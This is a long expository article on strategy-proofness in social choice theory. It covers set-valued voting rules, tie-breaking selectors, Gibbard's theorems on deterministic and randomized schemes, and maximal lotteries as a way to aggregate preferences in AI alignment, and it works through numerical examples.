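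Duggan and Schwartz show that the theorem still holds when participants disagree about which answers the selector might pick, and even when they give positive probability to answers outside the permitted set. The result assumes that if a lie produces a set that an optimist or a pessimist would prefer, the answers the liar thinks possible also improve by the optimist's or the pessimist's standard.

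### How the proof works

Duggan and Schwartz assume that a rule meets all four conditions and derive a contradiction. Like Gibbard and Satterthwaite, they build a social preference out of the rule and then apply a result in the tradition of Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow showed that when people rank three or more answers, a method of combining their rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions only if one person dictates the result.

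1. The lemma on gained and lost answers describes what can happen when one person changes their ballot. If the set gains x, the old set must have contained something that the old ballot ranks above x, or an optimist would have a successful lie. If the set loses y, the new set must contain something that the old ballot ranks below y, or a pessimist would have one. It follows that a permitted answer stays permitted when someone switches to a ballot with that answer on top. Otherwise, switching back would be a successful lie for an optimist who truly ranks it first.
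2. The next step concerns a top set, a group T of answers that everyone ranks above all the others. The rule can permit only members of T. To prove this, pick some x in T and a ranking with x first. By citizens' sovereignty the rule permits x at some profile, and by the lemma it still permits x as people switch to the chosen ranking one at a time. Once everyone has switched, residual resoluteness leaves {x}. Now suppose that the rule permitted an outsider y at the original profile, and let people switch from there to the same ranking. At each switch, either the outsider stays or the set contains something even lower on that person's original ballot, which is also outside T. The final set would then contain an outsider, but it is {x}.
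3. To construct the social preference between x and y, lift both to the top of every ballot and keep each person's order between them. Society prefers x to y if the rule now permits only x, however people arrange the remaining answers. This preference depends only on how people rank x against y. If everyone ranks x above y, then x by itself is a top set, so society prefers x.
4. The social preference is transitive. Suppose society prefers x to y and y to z, and lift all three to the top of every ballot. Only these three can be permitted, by the top-set step. The lemma also implies that the rule excludes any of the three to which society prefers another, which removes y and z and leaves {x}. Duggan and Schwartz prove that society prefers a sole permitted answer to every other answer, so it prefers x to z.
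5. Nobody has a veto over the social preference. Take any participant. By non-dictatorship, there is a profile where this person puts some x first and the rule permits another answer, y. Let the person rank x first and y second, let everyone else rank y first and x second, and let all agree on the rest. The lemma and the top-set step keep y in the permitted set, and residual resoluteness makes it the only member. Society therefore prefers y to x although this person opposes it.

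Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein, among others, proved in the 1970s that with three or more answers, a social preference with the properties in steps 3 and 4 always gives somebody a veto. This contradicts step 5, so no rule meets all four conditions. Arrow's own theorem is not quite enough to prove this, because a set-valued rule may permit both x and y when they are at the top, and society then has no preference between them.

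### When people attach probabilities to the pick

Duggan and Schwartz count a lie as manipulation only if it could benefit the liar under every belief about the selector. Other theorists assume that people hold particular probabilities, and they find that even fewer rules prevent manipulation.

Barberà, Dutta and Sen (2001), in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences*, let participants submit rankings of sets rather than of single answers. Behind each ranking are a utility v(x) for every answer and a positive weight λ(x), which measures how likely the person thinks x is to be the final choice. The weights sum to 1. When the rule returns the set X, the person rules out all other answers and scales the remaining weights up in proportion, so X has the value

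V(X) = Σ λ(x)v(x) / Σ λ(x), with both sums over the answers in X.

In an example from *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, the answers a, b and c have utilities 1, 2 and 3, and beliefs about the selector give them weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The set {b} then has value 2, the full set 1.7, and {a, c} 11/7, or about 1.57. With equal weights, all three sets would have value 2, so the ranking comes from the beliefs alone.

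Barberà and colleagues assume that there are at least three answers and that the rule returns each one on its own at some profile. They also require unanimity, meaning that the rule returns any set that everyone ranks on top. When participants may have any weights and any utilities, only dictatorial rules are strategy-proof. When all participants treat the answers in a set as equally likely, the only other strategy-proof rule is the bi-dictatorial rule, which permits the favorites of two fixed people, whatever the others report.

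A simple case shows why equal weights make the difference. Suppose person 1 is one of the two and the other puts c first. An honest report gives the set {a, c}, and putting b first gives {b, c}. With equal chances, the lie replaces a one-half chance of a with a one-half chance of b, which leaves person 1 worse off. But suppose person 1 gives a, b and c the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Then a has a 25 per cent chance against c, and b has a two-thirds chance. At the usual utilities, person 1's expected utility is 0.25 from honesty and 0.6 from lying.

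In groups of two, the bi-dictatorial rule with both people in charge is the same as the first-choices rule. In larger groups, the first-choices rule can be manipulated even when each permitted answer has an equal chance of being chosen. In the running example, person 1 can lie to enlarge the permitted set from {a, c} to {a, b, c}, because person 2 still puts a first. With equal chances, the honest set is worth 0.5 to person 1, and the larger set is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or about 0.63. Neither an optimist nor a pessimist would see a gain, since the best and worst answers stay the same, so Duggan and Schwartz's test does not detect the lie.

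*Multi-valued strategy-proof social choice rules* (Ching and Zhou, 2002) returns to ordinary ballots that rank single answers. It counts a rule as manipulable if a lie would benefit a participant under some weights and some utilities that fit the participant's ranking. A lie meets this standard much more easily than Duggan and Schwartz's, and a rule passes only if honesty is best under every fixed order. Only dictatorial and constant rules pass. The theorem assumes at least three answers, each of which the rule permits at some profile, so the only constant rule it covers is the one that always permits every answer. It does not require residual resoluteness.

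The first step is to show that a rule of this kind must permit either exactly one answer or all of them. If the set contained a and b but not c, we could move c to the top of every ballot, one person at a time, without c ever entering the set. But the rule must permit an answer that tops every ballot, as in the proof above.

Suppose the rule permits everything at some profiles and a single answer at others. Ballots can change one at a time, so at some point one person's switch from ballot Q to ballot R must turn the full set into {x}. If Q is the person's true ranking, x must be last on it, since otherwise the switch could benefit them by removing something worse. If R is their true ranking, x must be first on it, since otherwise switching back could benefit them by adding something better.

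This person could also submit a third ballot that ranks x neither first nor last. If the rule then permits everything, comparing this ballot with R shows that x is last on it. If the rule permits a single answer, comparing this ballot with Q shows that the answer is x and that x is first on the ballot. Both conclusions contradict the ballot's ranking of x. A rule that passes must therefore permit everything at every profile or exactly one answer at every profile, and in the second case it is dictatorial by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

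These results hold even when everyone has the same beliefs about the selector. Rodríguez Álvarez (2025), in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers*, gives all participants the same initial weights. For all but exceptional weights, dictatorial rules are still the only ones that are both unanimous and strategy-proof. Equal weights across alternatives are one exception, because the bi-dictatorial rule then also meets both conditions.

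Drawing the permitted set at random adds little. According to *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, if participants may have any weights, a unanimous and strategy-proof rule can only draw one participant with fixed probabilities and return that person's favorite. With equal weights, it can draw a pair of participants and permit both favorites. A wider family of rules exists only with exactly three answers and at least four participants.

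### Which rules escape, and at what price

Defenders of set-valued rules can point out that the first-choices rule satisfies three of Duggan and Schwartz's conditions, including non-manipulability. An optimist gains nothing by lying, because the honest set already contains their favorite. A pessimist gains nothing either, because lying can remove only their own favorite from the set, and that can't improve the set's worst answer. The rule fails only residual resoluteness. If 99 people put x first and one puts y first, it permits both.

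Sato (2007), in *On strategy-proof social choice correspondences*, criticizes the theorem on this point. The Pareto rule also fails residual resoluteness, and Sato observes that the theorem excludes both rules because they fail this condition, not because they are vulnerable to lies. Barberà and colleagues had already called a similar requirement, near unanimity, "less innocuous" than the usual assumptions. Near unanimity comes from a 2002 theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoît and requires the rule to return x alone whenever all but one person put x first.

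*Strategic Manipulability is Inescapable*, a 1993 working paper that was an earlier version of Duggan and Schwartz's work, does without residual resoluteness by strengthening two of the other conditions. It requires that each answer be the only permitted one at some profile, and that no participant's first choice always be in the permitted set. No non-manipulable rule meets both conditions. So if a non-manipulable rule can return each answer alone, at least one participant's first choice is always permitted, and if the rule also treats all participants alike, every participant's first choice is always permitted.

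Keeping reports honest this way means keeping even very unpopular answers. If a thousand evaluators rank ten drafts, a draft that 999 of them put last stays in the set as long as one person puts it first. Duggan and Schwartz call procedures of this kind "exceedingly irresolute". According to Sato, Gärdenfors conjectured in 1976 that strategy-proof rules with standard fairness properties would be too indecisive for practical use. The result supports his conjecture for groups with varied tastes, where the selector would often be choosing among most of the answers.

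Sato also reaches the first-choices rule in a theorem that gives people no probabilities. Participants know only which answers are permitted, but they have a definite attitude to that uncertainty. One kind of participant compares two sets by their worst answers and, if these are the same, removes them and compares the next worst. Another kind starts with the best answers and works down. With at least three people and three answers, no rule that treats all people and all answers alike and ever returns a single answer is safe from both kinds of participant.

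The lie in the running example illustrates this. Someone who compares {a, c} with {a, b, c} from the top finds a in both, removes it, and then prefers b to c. Person 1 would therefore lie if they compared sets this way, even with no belief about the selector. To resist Sato's conclusion, a defender of Kelly's test has to hold that people who know nothing about the selector don't favor one set over another on such grounds.

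Duggan and Schwartz grant part of the case for ignorance. They write that an unpredictable tie-break "dulls the bite" of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because people who could manipulate a rule may not know it, even if they know everyone's preferences. Their theorem does not fully remove this difficulty. It guarantees that, for any belief, someone with suitable utilities would gain, but a person with fixed utilities and no belief cannot tell whether they would. In the cycle, a participant who values b at 0.9 needs some opinion on whether a is more than nine times as likely as c.

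They also suggest that lies that only shrink the permitted set might be tolerable. If the honest set contains only acceptable answers, any answer that survives such a lie is acceptable too. The lie in the cycle only shrinks the set, since b was already permitted, but it still harms the third person, who ranks b last and might otherwise have got c or a. Duggan and Schwartz leave open whether their theorem would hold if such lies didn't count as manipulation, and note that their proof relies on ruling them out.

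Someone who accepts the objection can defend honest reporting only with a selector about which nobody can form a sensible belief, like the opaque protocol that Brandt and Brill suggested. Brandt's *Group-Strategyproof Irresolute Social Choice Functions* (2010) left open whether anyone could build one.

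## The view that only the final output counts

Unlike an opaque protocol, a fixed order that everyone knows lets participants work out which answer the selector will take from any permitted set. They can then compare single answers using the rankings they already have, without a set extension or beliefs about probabilities. On this view, participants face only the composite rule, and any reason they have to lie comes from that rule as a whole.

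The view fits how the subject began. In the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek quotes Gibbard's description of a manipulator as someone who misreports and so "secures an outcome he prefers to the 'honest' outcome". Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, introduces the theorem by observing that a group often need not rank all the alternatives, because it must select only one. *Manipulability of consular election rules (2016)* calls the study of lying under set-valued rules "ill-defined" in a certain sense. Adding a selector removes this difficulty because the output is then one of the answers that people have ranked.

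Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind say in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking* that a manipulator should take the tie-breaking rule into account. They point out that much of the earlier literature avoids the issue by asking only whether a manipulator can make a chosen answer one of the winners, or the only winner. Asking the first question means assuming that ties go the manipulator's way, and asking the second means assuming that they go against the manipulator. So even a question that seems to be about sets can contain an assumption about the selector.

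### A known order in the running example

Suppose everyone knows that the selector picks whichever permitted option comes first in the order b, c, a. Honest ballots produce the set {a, c}, so the selector picks c and person 1's utility is 0. If person 1 falsely puts b first, the set becomes {a, b, c}, so the selector picks b and person 1's utility is 0.9. Putting c first would leave the output at c, so falsely putting b first is person 1's best ballot.

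Person 2 also puts a first, and has the same opportunity if they rank b above c. If both lie, the rule permits {b, c} and the selector again picks b. The permitted set then no longer includes draft a, although it is the true first choice of two of the three people.

The composite rule turns out to be simple. It returns b if anyone puts b first. If nobody does, it returns c if anyone puts c first, and it returns a only if everyone puts a first. Of the six possible rankings, only a-b-c ever gives its holder a reason to lie:

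- People who rank b first always get b.
- People who rank c first get c unless somebody else puts b first, and they cannot prevent that.
- People who rank the drafts a-c-b can avoid c only by bringing in b, which they like even less.
- People who rank the drafts a-b-c gain by putting b first whenever somebody else puts c first and nobody else puts b first. With two other participants, this is true of three of the nine combinations of their first choices.

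Changing the selector's order changes who has a reason to lie, but every fixed order gives someone a reason at some profile. If the order is x, y, z, these are the people who rank z first, x second and y last.

A selector can also make a lie worthwhile when the lie produces a single winner and the selector is not needed. Suppose three people vote under plurality with an alphabetical tie-break. One puts a first, one puts b first, and the third ranks c above b and b above a. Honest reports produce a three-way tie, which the selector resolves in favor of a, the third person's worst answer. If the third person votes for b instead, b wins outright. Neither Kelly's extension nor Fishburn's counts this as an improvement, because the tied set also contained c, the third person's favorite. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory (2021)* observes that a single voter can manipulate plurality once it has a deterministic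 tie-breaker.

### What follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The trouble is not peculiar to these rules. The following statement is a direct consequence of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

> **Consequence.** Suppose there are at least three answers, participants may hold any strict ranking, and F is unanimous. Then for every deterministic selector t, the composite rule t(P, F(P)) is either manipulable or dictatorial. If it is dictatorial, F permits the dictator's first choice at every profile.

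The derivation has four steps.

1. Take any answer x and a profile in which everyone ranks x first. Since F is unanimous, it permits only x. The selector must return a member of the permitted set, so the output is x.
2. The same argument works for every answer. All the answers, of which there are at least three, therefore occur as outputs of the composite rule.
3. Since t is deterministic, the composite rule assigns exactly one answer to each profile. It therefore meets the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and if it is strategy-proof, it is dictatorial.
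4. Under a dictatorial composite rule, the output is always the dictator's first choice. The output always belongs to F(P), so F must always permit that choice.

Conversely, if F always permits a particular participant's first choice, a selector that always returns that choice is strategy-proof. A unanimous rule therefore has a strategy-proof deterministic selector exactly when there is a participant whose first choice it always permits. The first-choices rule and the Pareto rule meet this condition. In the running example, the selector could always take person 3's favorite, which is c. Nobody could then gain by lying, but persons 1 and 2 would have no influence.

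Most other rules do not meet the condition. Under plurality, Borda's rule and the top cycle, two or more people can keep another person's favorite out of the permitted set by agreeing on a different option. With at least three participants, no deterministic selector makes any of these rules strategy-proof.

Two terms from *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem (2018)* help explain what goes wrong. A group is decisive over an answer if that answer wins whenever all the group's members put it on top. A dictator is a single person who is decisive over every answer. When the first-choices rule is followed by the order b, c, a, each person alone is decisive over b, while only the whole group is decisive over a or c. Someone who wants a but fears c cannot secure a, but they can secure b by putting it on top, so they are tempted to do that.

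### Selectors that read the rankings

A selector can also use the rankings, for example by taking the permitted answer with the most first places. In the running example it would return a, which seems a better choice than c. The first-choices rule passes Kelly's test, but adding this selector turns it into plurality, with a further tie-break for any remaining ties, and plurality fails the test.

The derivation above applies even to more sophisticated selectors, because it assumes only that t returns one permitted answer for each profile and places no limit on how t uses the rankings. A language model would also be a deterministic selector if it always made the same pick from the same rankings and permitted set, however it arrived at that pick.

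Letting one participant break ties does not help either, unless F always permits that person's favorite. In the Condorcet cycle (a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b), the Condorcet rule permits all three answers. If the first person breaks ties, the output is a, which is the second person's worst answer. If the second person reports c-b-a instead, c beats both a and b by two votes to one, so the rule permits only c. The second person prefers c to a and so gains by lying, although the Condorcet rule passes both Kelly's and Fishburn's tests when rankings are strict.

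Replacing rankings with another kind of input does not help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived his result from a more general theorem about game forms. A game form specifies how the outcome depends on what each participant does, which might be giving scores or choosing from a menu. A participant has a dominant strategy if one action is best whatever the others do. Only game forms that have a dictator or allow at most two outcomes guarantee every participant a dominant strategy for any utilities they might have. The theorem covers only systems in which chance plays no role, so a selector that draws lots needs separate treatment.

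Other good properties of F do survive the selector. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences (2015)* notes that if a set-valued rule is efficient, so is every single-valued rule that picks from its permitted sets. If F never permits a Pareto-dominated answer, the selector can't choose one. One can check efficiency at each profile separately, but checking strategy-proofness requires comparing the outputs at two profiles. Even if the permitted sets at those profiles give no incentive to misreport, the selected outputs may. A designer can therefore establish efficiency by studying F alone but has to include t to establish strategy-proofness.

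### Auctions

A selector may do no harm when people's preferences follow a restricted pattern. Second-price auctions are a clear example. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes how they work. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's payoff is the value they place on the item minus the price, and everyone else's payoff is 0. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the second bidder wins and pays 4.

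Now suppose the third bidder also values the item at 6 and bids 6. The permitted set contains two possible winners, and a selector must choose between them. The second-highest bid is now 6, so the winner pays 6 for an item worth 6 to them and gains nothing. The loser also gains nothing, so neither bidder has any reason to influence the selector's choice.

The same reasoning shows that no selector can make a false bid worthwhile. Let v be a bidder's true value and p the highest bid among the others. Any bid either wins at price p, for a payoff of v − p, or loses, for a payoff of 0. An honest bid always gets the better result, since it wins if v is above p and loses if v is below p. If v equals p, the selector determines the result, but both results are worth 0.

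This argument assumes that bidders care only about whether they win and what they pay. If a bidder also minds which rival gets the item, a tie between two others can matter to them. The Stanford chapter calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy" and considers them ubiquitous in AI systems, for example among people who don't want anyone to see instructions for building a bomb. When several people share one output, as with the chatbot's answer, the choice affects all of them, so none is in the position of a losing bidder who doesn't care which rival wins.

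### Single-peaked preferences

Another exception arises when the possible answers lie on a line, such as a scale from 0 to 10. A person's preferences are single-peaked if they have an ideal point (the peak) and like answers less and less as one moves away from it in either direction. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, choosing the median of the reported peaks is strategy-proof.

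With an even number of participants, there are two middle peaks. Let F permit both peaks and every point between them. No other point can beat a permitted one by a majority, since at least half the participants prefer the permitted point. Whether people have a reason to lie depends on the selector.

Always taking the lower of the two middle peaks is strategy-proof. Someone whose peak is below the output cannot pull it down by reporting a lower peak, because the two middle peaks stay the same. If they report a peak above the output, they either leave it unchanged or push it up, away from their ideal. Someone whose peak is above the output can likewise only leave it unchanged or push it down. Anyone whose peak is the output already has their favorite.

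Taking the midpoint is not strategy-proof. Suppose two people have peaks at 2 and 8. Honest reports give 5, but if the first person reports 0, the midpoint moves to 4, which is closer to 2. The table compares four selectors.

| Selector | Honest reports (2, 8) | First person reports 0 | Second person reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower middle peak | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Upper middle peak | 8 | 8 | 10 |
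| Permitted point nearest to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Only the midpoint rewards either lie. The lower middle peak may seem unfair to the second person, but a designer can get a compromise without using the midpoint. Choosing the permitted point nearest to 5 is also strategy-proof, and it gives the same output as the midpoint here when both people report honestly. This rule is equivalent to adding a fixed vote at 5 and taking the median of the three votes. Choosing the lower middle peak is equivalent to adding a fixed vote at 0, and choosing the upper is equivalent to adding one at 10. All three rules are generalized medians, which the Stanford chapter presents as a way around the impossibility results when preferences are single-peaked.

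If both people report strategically to the midpoint selector, the damage to the output depends on their peaks. With peaks at 2 and 8, they end up reporting 0 and 10, and the output is still 5. With peaks at 2 and 4, the honest midpoint is 3, but the first person reports 0 and the second reports 8, which gives 4, the second person's peak. Neither can then do better by changing their report.

### Whether an arbitrary tie-break matters

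Defenders of set-level analysis can accept all these calculations and still question their importance. Duggan and Schwartz grant that ties get resolved but consider many tie-breaks "normatively arbitrary" or otherwise uninteresting. They argue that in such cases the set-valued rule is the procedure people care about. Endriss reaches a similar conclusion by observing that no natural voting rule always returns one winner without an added tie-break.

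Studying F separately can help a designer find the source of a problem. A lie that succeeds under Kelly's test indicates a fault in the set-valued rule, whereas person 1's lie in the running example benefits them only under some selectors. A designer who knows only that the composite rule is manipulable can't tell these two cases apart.

But an arbitrary tie-break still matters to the participants. The lie is worth 0.9 to Person 1 whether or not the order b, c, a has a principled justification. The designer cannot solve the problem by choosing another order, because every fixed order gives somebody an incentive to lie.

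The reply is more persuasive when ties are rare. Duggan and Schwartz had this possibility in mind when they objected that the theorem rules out ties altogether. Obraztsova and colleagues observe that an election with many voters and few candidates usually has a single top scorer, but that this need not hold when there are many alternatives, as when software agents vote on a joint plan of action. Under the first-choices rule, the selector must choose whenever two people disagree about which answer is best.

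## The view that chance should choose

A fixed order always favors the same answers, and participants who know the order can plan their reports around it. A lottery that gives every permitted answer the same chance seems to avoid both problems, because it favors no answer and nobody can predict the result. It also resolves the conflict between anonymity and neutrality in the two-person tie, since a fair coin treats both people and both answers alike.

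People who cannot foresee a random pick may still know the odds, and a false report can change them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended his earlier work to this case. He had argued that it makes no sense to study the manipulability of a rule with ties without considering how it breaks them. If it breaks them by lot, its outcomes are in effect lotteries, and the question is whether someone can get a better lottery by lying.

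### Equal chances for answers or for people

There are two common ways to draw from a permitted set. A uniform pick gives each permitted answer the same chance. Random-ballot selection draws one submitted ranking at random and takes its highest-ranked permitted answer. *Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) compares the two under Borda's rule when half the voters rank a-b-c and half rank c-b-a, so that all three answers tie. A uniform pick gives each answer a one-third chance, whereas a random ballot gives a and c one half each and never selects b. The Schulze voting method, which Debian and Wikimedia have used, breaks ties with a random ballot.

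The two methods also respond differently to near-copies. Suppose the permitted set is {a, c}, and someone adds a lightly reworded version of c that is also permitted. A uniform pick returns one of the two versions of c with probability two thirds, instead of one half before the addition. Under random-ballot selection, the chance stays the same if everyone ranks the two versions next to each other. Aziz and colleagues credit this argument to the economist Nicolaus Tideman.

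The choice between the two lotteries also determines whether person 1 has a reason to lie in the running example. Persons 1 and 2 put a first and person 3 puts c first. Person 1 values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, and is considering putting b first.

| Selector | Chances of a, b, c if person 1 is honest | Expected utility | Chances of a, b, c if person 1 puts b first | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
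| Uniform pick | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.633 |
| Random ballot | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0.667 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.633 |

The permitted sets are {a, c} and {a, b, c} in both rows, but the incentives are opposite. Under a uniform pick, person 2's ballot already gives a the same chance as every other permitted option, so person 1 can rank b first to add it to the set and reduce the chance of c from 1/2 to 1/3. Under random-ballot selection, c has a 1/3 chance whatever person 1 reports, so the lie only moves a probability of 1/3 from a to b, which person 1 likes less.

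The result for the random ballot does not depend on the figure of 0.9. If b is worth v to person 1, the lie gives (1 + v)/3. Honesty gives 1/2 under a uniform pick, so the lie is better whenever v is above 0.5. Under a random ballot, honesty gives 2/3, so the lie would be better only if v were above 1, which is impossible because person 1 prefers a to b.

### Gibbard's theorem on voting and chance

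Gibbard studies decision schemes, which assign every profile of strict rankings a lottery over the answers. A utility function fits a ranking if it gives higher values to higher-ranked answers. A scheme is strategy-proof if no false report raises anyone's expected utility under any utility function that fits their true ranking. This standard is demanding, because a scheme is manipulable even if a lie raises expected utility under only one such function. The uniform pick is therefore not strategy-proof in the running example, although the lie would hurt someone who valued b at 0.2.

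The theorem uses two kinds of simple scheme. A unilateral scheme depends only on one fixed person's ballot. A duple scheme always chooses from the same two answers.

> **Theorem (Gibbard, 1977).** Every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes, each of which is unilateral or duple.

One such mixture draws a ballot at random and returns its first choice. Another draws two answers at random and holds a majority vote between them. A third tosses a coin to decide which of these two methods to use. Gibbard calls all three unattractive. He writes that one might have hoped for something better, such as a scheme that selects a set of good answers from the ballots in a reasonable way and then chooses among them by lot. The theorem shows that such a scheme is strategy-proof only if it is equivalent to such a mixture.

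The proof begins with one person swapping two neighboring answers in their ranking. In a strategy-proof scheme, the swap can move probability only between those two answers, and only towards the one that rises. Suppose changing a-b-c to b-a-c lowered the chance of c. Someone whose true ranking was a-b-c, and who liked a and b almost equally but c much less, would then gain by making the swap. If the swap raised the chance of c, someone with the true ranking b-a-c and similar utilities would gain by reporting a-b-c instead. The uniform pick violates this condition in the running example, because the chance of c falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although person 1 ranks it last on both ballots.

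Gibbard then separates each person's influence from everyone else's. For each answer, he finds the least probability that a person could add, across all possible reports by the others, by moving it from the bottom of their ballot to its actual place. These guaranteed amounts form that person's unilateral scheme. After he subtracts these amounts for everyone, the effect of swapping two answers depends only on how people rank those two against each other. The remaining probability therefore splits into duple schemes, apart from a part that no ballot affects.

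### Why unanimity leaves only random dictatorship

A random dictatorship draws one participant, with probabilities fixed in advance, and returns that person's first choice. Gibbard's first corollary, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, concerns strategy-proof schemes that never choose a Pareto-dominated answer. With at least three answers, all of them are random dictatorships. A similar argument applies to a unanimous set-valued rule F followed by any selector:

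1. If everyone ranks z first, F permits only z, so the composite rule returns z with certainty.
2. Suppose the mixture included a duple scheme that chooses between x and y. When everyone ranked some third answer z first, this scheme would still return x or y, which contradicts the first step. The mixture therefore contains only unilateral schemes.
3. Take one of these unilateral schemes and the person whose ballot it uses. When everyone ranks z first, it must return z. Since it ignores the other ballots, it must also return z whenever this one person ranks z first, so it always returns this person's first choice.

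So if the composite rule is strategy-proof, it is a random dictatorship. It may draw some people more often than others. If it always draws the same person, it is an ordinary dictatorship.

*Strongly nonmanipulable multi-valued collective choice rules* (Feldman, 1980) is the classic treatment of set-valued rules held to this kind of standard. The result for uniform picks follows from the argument above. Suppose person i ranks x first and everyone else ranks y first. A random dictatorship then returns x with the probability of drawing person i. A uniform pick can give x only probability 0, 1/2 or 1, because only x and y can occur. Each person's chance of being drawn must therefore be 0, 1/2 or 1, which leaves only dictatorships and the bi-dictatorial rule. In a group of three or more, no uniform pick from a unanimous rule can be both strategy-proof and treat everyone alike.

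### Which permitted sets allow an honest lottery

Gibbard's theorem also shows which set-valued rules can have a strategy-proof selector. The following statement follows from the theorem but is not one of Gibbard's own corollaries.

> **Consequence.** Suppose there are at least three answers, rankings are strict, and F is unanimous and treats all participants alike. Some selector, random or not, makes the composite rule strategy-proof if and only if F permits every participant's first choice at every profile.

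Suppose such a selector exists. The composite rule is then a random dictatorship, so it draws at least one participant, k, with positive probability. At every profile, k's first choice has a positive chance of being the output, so F must permit it. Since F does not depend on who cast which ballot, swapping k's ballot with another person's leaves the permitted set unchanged. F must therefore permit everyone's first choice.

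Conversely, suppose F always permits every first choice. Random-ballot selection then returns the first choice on the drawn ballot. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if their ballot is drawn, and in that case honesty gives them their favorite.

The first-choices rule and the Pareto rule meet this condition, as they met the one for deterministic selectors. Plurality, Borda's rule and the top cycle again fail it. So do the Condorcet rule, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, because they return only the Condorcet winner when one exists, even if some people rank another answer first.

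In the three-person cycle (a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b), person 1 can gain by misreporting when a random ballot chooses from the top cycle. Honest reports give each answer a one-third chance, which is worth 0.633 to person 1 if they value b at 0.9. The false report b-a-c again makes b the Condorcet winner, so person 1 gets 0.9 for certain. Aziz and colleagues mention one argument for random ballots, that a strategic voter risks a worse outcome if the result is a tie. Here the false report prevents a tie, so the false ballot is never used to break one.

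Chance does not make honest reporting possible for any more rules of this kind, because a rule that always permits every first choice also has a strategy-proof deterministic selector. That selector must follow one person's report, whereas a random ballot gives all participants equal influence. The lottery therefore makes the selection fair to participants, but the rule must still keep every first choice in the permitted set.

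*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms That Do Not Leave 'Too Much'* concludes that a mechanism that satisfies a unanimity condition and leaves only a limited role to chance is either dictatorial or, in Barberà's term, uniformly manipulable. A designer who rules out dictatorship therefore cannot keep reports honest by letting the ballots settle nearly everything and holding a lottery only for the rare tie.

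### Weaker standards for lotteries

Some theorists respond by adopting a weaker standard than Gibbard's. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a lie as successful only if it raises the liar's expected utility for every utility function that fits their ranking. They call the resulting standard weak strategy-proofness and Gibbard's strong strategy-proofness. The first-choices rule followed by a uniform pick meets the weak standard, because person 1's lie raises their expected utility only when b is worth more than 0.5 to them. The Condorcet rule followed by a uniform pick also meets it.

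Many other lotteries meet the weak standard. For example, a rule can choose each answer with a probability proportional to its number of first places raised to some power. The first power gives the random ballot. Higher powers favor popular answers more and bring the rule as close to plurality as the designer likes. Brandt and Lederer prove that all these rules are weakly strategy-proof and that only the first power is strongly strategy-proof.

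The earlier plurality example illustrates the difference. One person ranks a-b-c, two put b first and two put c first. If chances are proportional to squared vote counts, honest reports give a, b and c chances of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. If the first person votes for b instead, the chances become 0, 9/13 and 4/13. If that person values b at 0.9, they get about 0.51 on average from an honest vote and 0.62 from a vote for b. If they value b at 0.2, they get about 0.20 from an honest vote and 0.14 from a vote for b, so the rule passes the weak test.

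This gives little assurance to a designer who wants honest reports, because people know their own utilities. Person 1 needs only a lie that suits them, not one that would suit everybody with the same ranking. The weak standard is more useful if people rank the answers without considering how much better one is than another. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* proposes a standard between the two, which protects only against lies by people whose utility functions belong to a specified set. A uniform pick would give person 1 no reason to lie if the designer could be sure that b was worth at most half as much as a.

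Brandt and Lederer show that no uniform pick can satisfy even weak strategy-proofness while always choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one and never choosing a Pareto-dominated answer. No rule that uses only pairwise majority margins and treats answers alike can be weakly strategy-proof and always avoid Pareto-dominated answers.

The situation is worse when people may be indifferent between answers. Gibbard points out that his theorem does not cover this case. In a serial dictatorship, for example, one person narrows the answers to their favorites and a second person chooses among those. This is strategy-proof but is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. He thinks it offers little way around the theorem, because the theorem still applies at every profile where nobody is indifferent. Brandt and Lederer study uniform picks that never choose a Pareto-dominated answer, and find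 that even the weak standard allows only lotteries over the favorites of at most two fixed people.

### Lotteries in AI alignment

A language model that samples its replies gives each one some probability, so several researchers treat the trained model as a lottery over answers. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose using a maximal lottery. For two answers x and y, let M(x, y) be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery q beats it on average, meaning that the average of M(x, y) is at least 0 when x is drawn from p and y from q.

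If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery returns it with certainty. In the three-person cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this even split reflects the disagreement better than RLHF, in which small accidents of training would probably give one of the three answers a slightly higher reward and bias the model towards it. They also prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of training methods that look for a policy no other policy can beat on average, approximates maximal lotteries.

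The case for maximal lotteries rests on representing majorities, not on preventing lies. According to Brandt and colleagues, the essential set, which contains the answers that can have positive probability in a maximal lottery, is Kelly-strategy-proof when rankings are strict. But this protection disappears once people know the probabilities. In the cycle, person 1 can make b the Condorcet winner by reporting b-a-c, as under the top cycle, so maximal lotteries are not strongly strategy-proof. Brandt and Lederer's result on pairwise margins implies that they are not weakly strategy-proof in general either.

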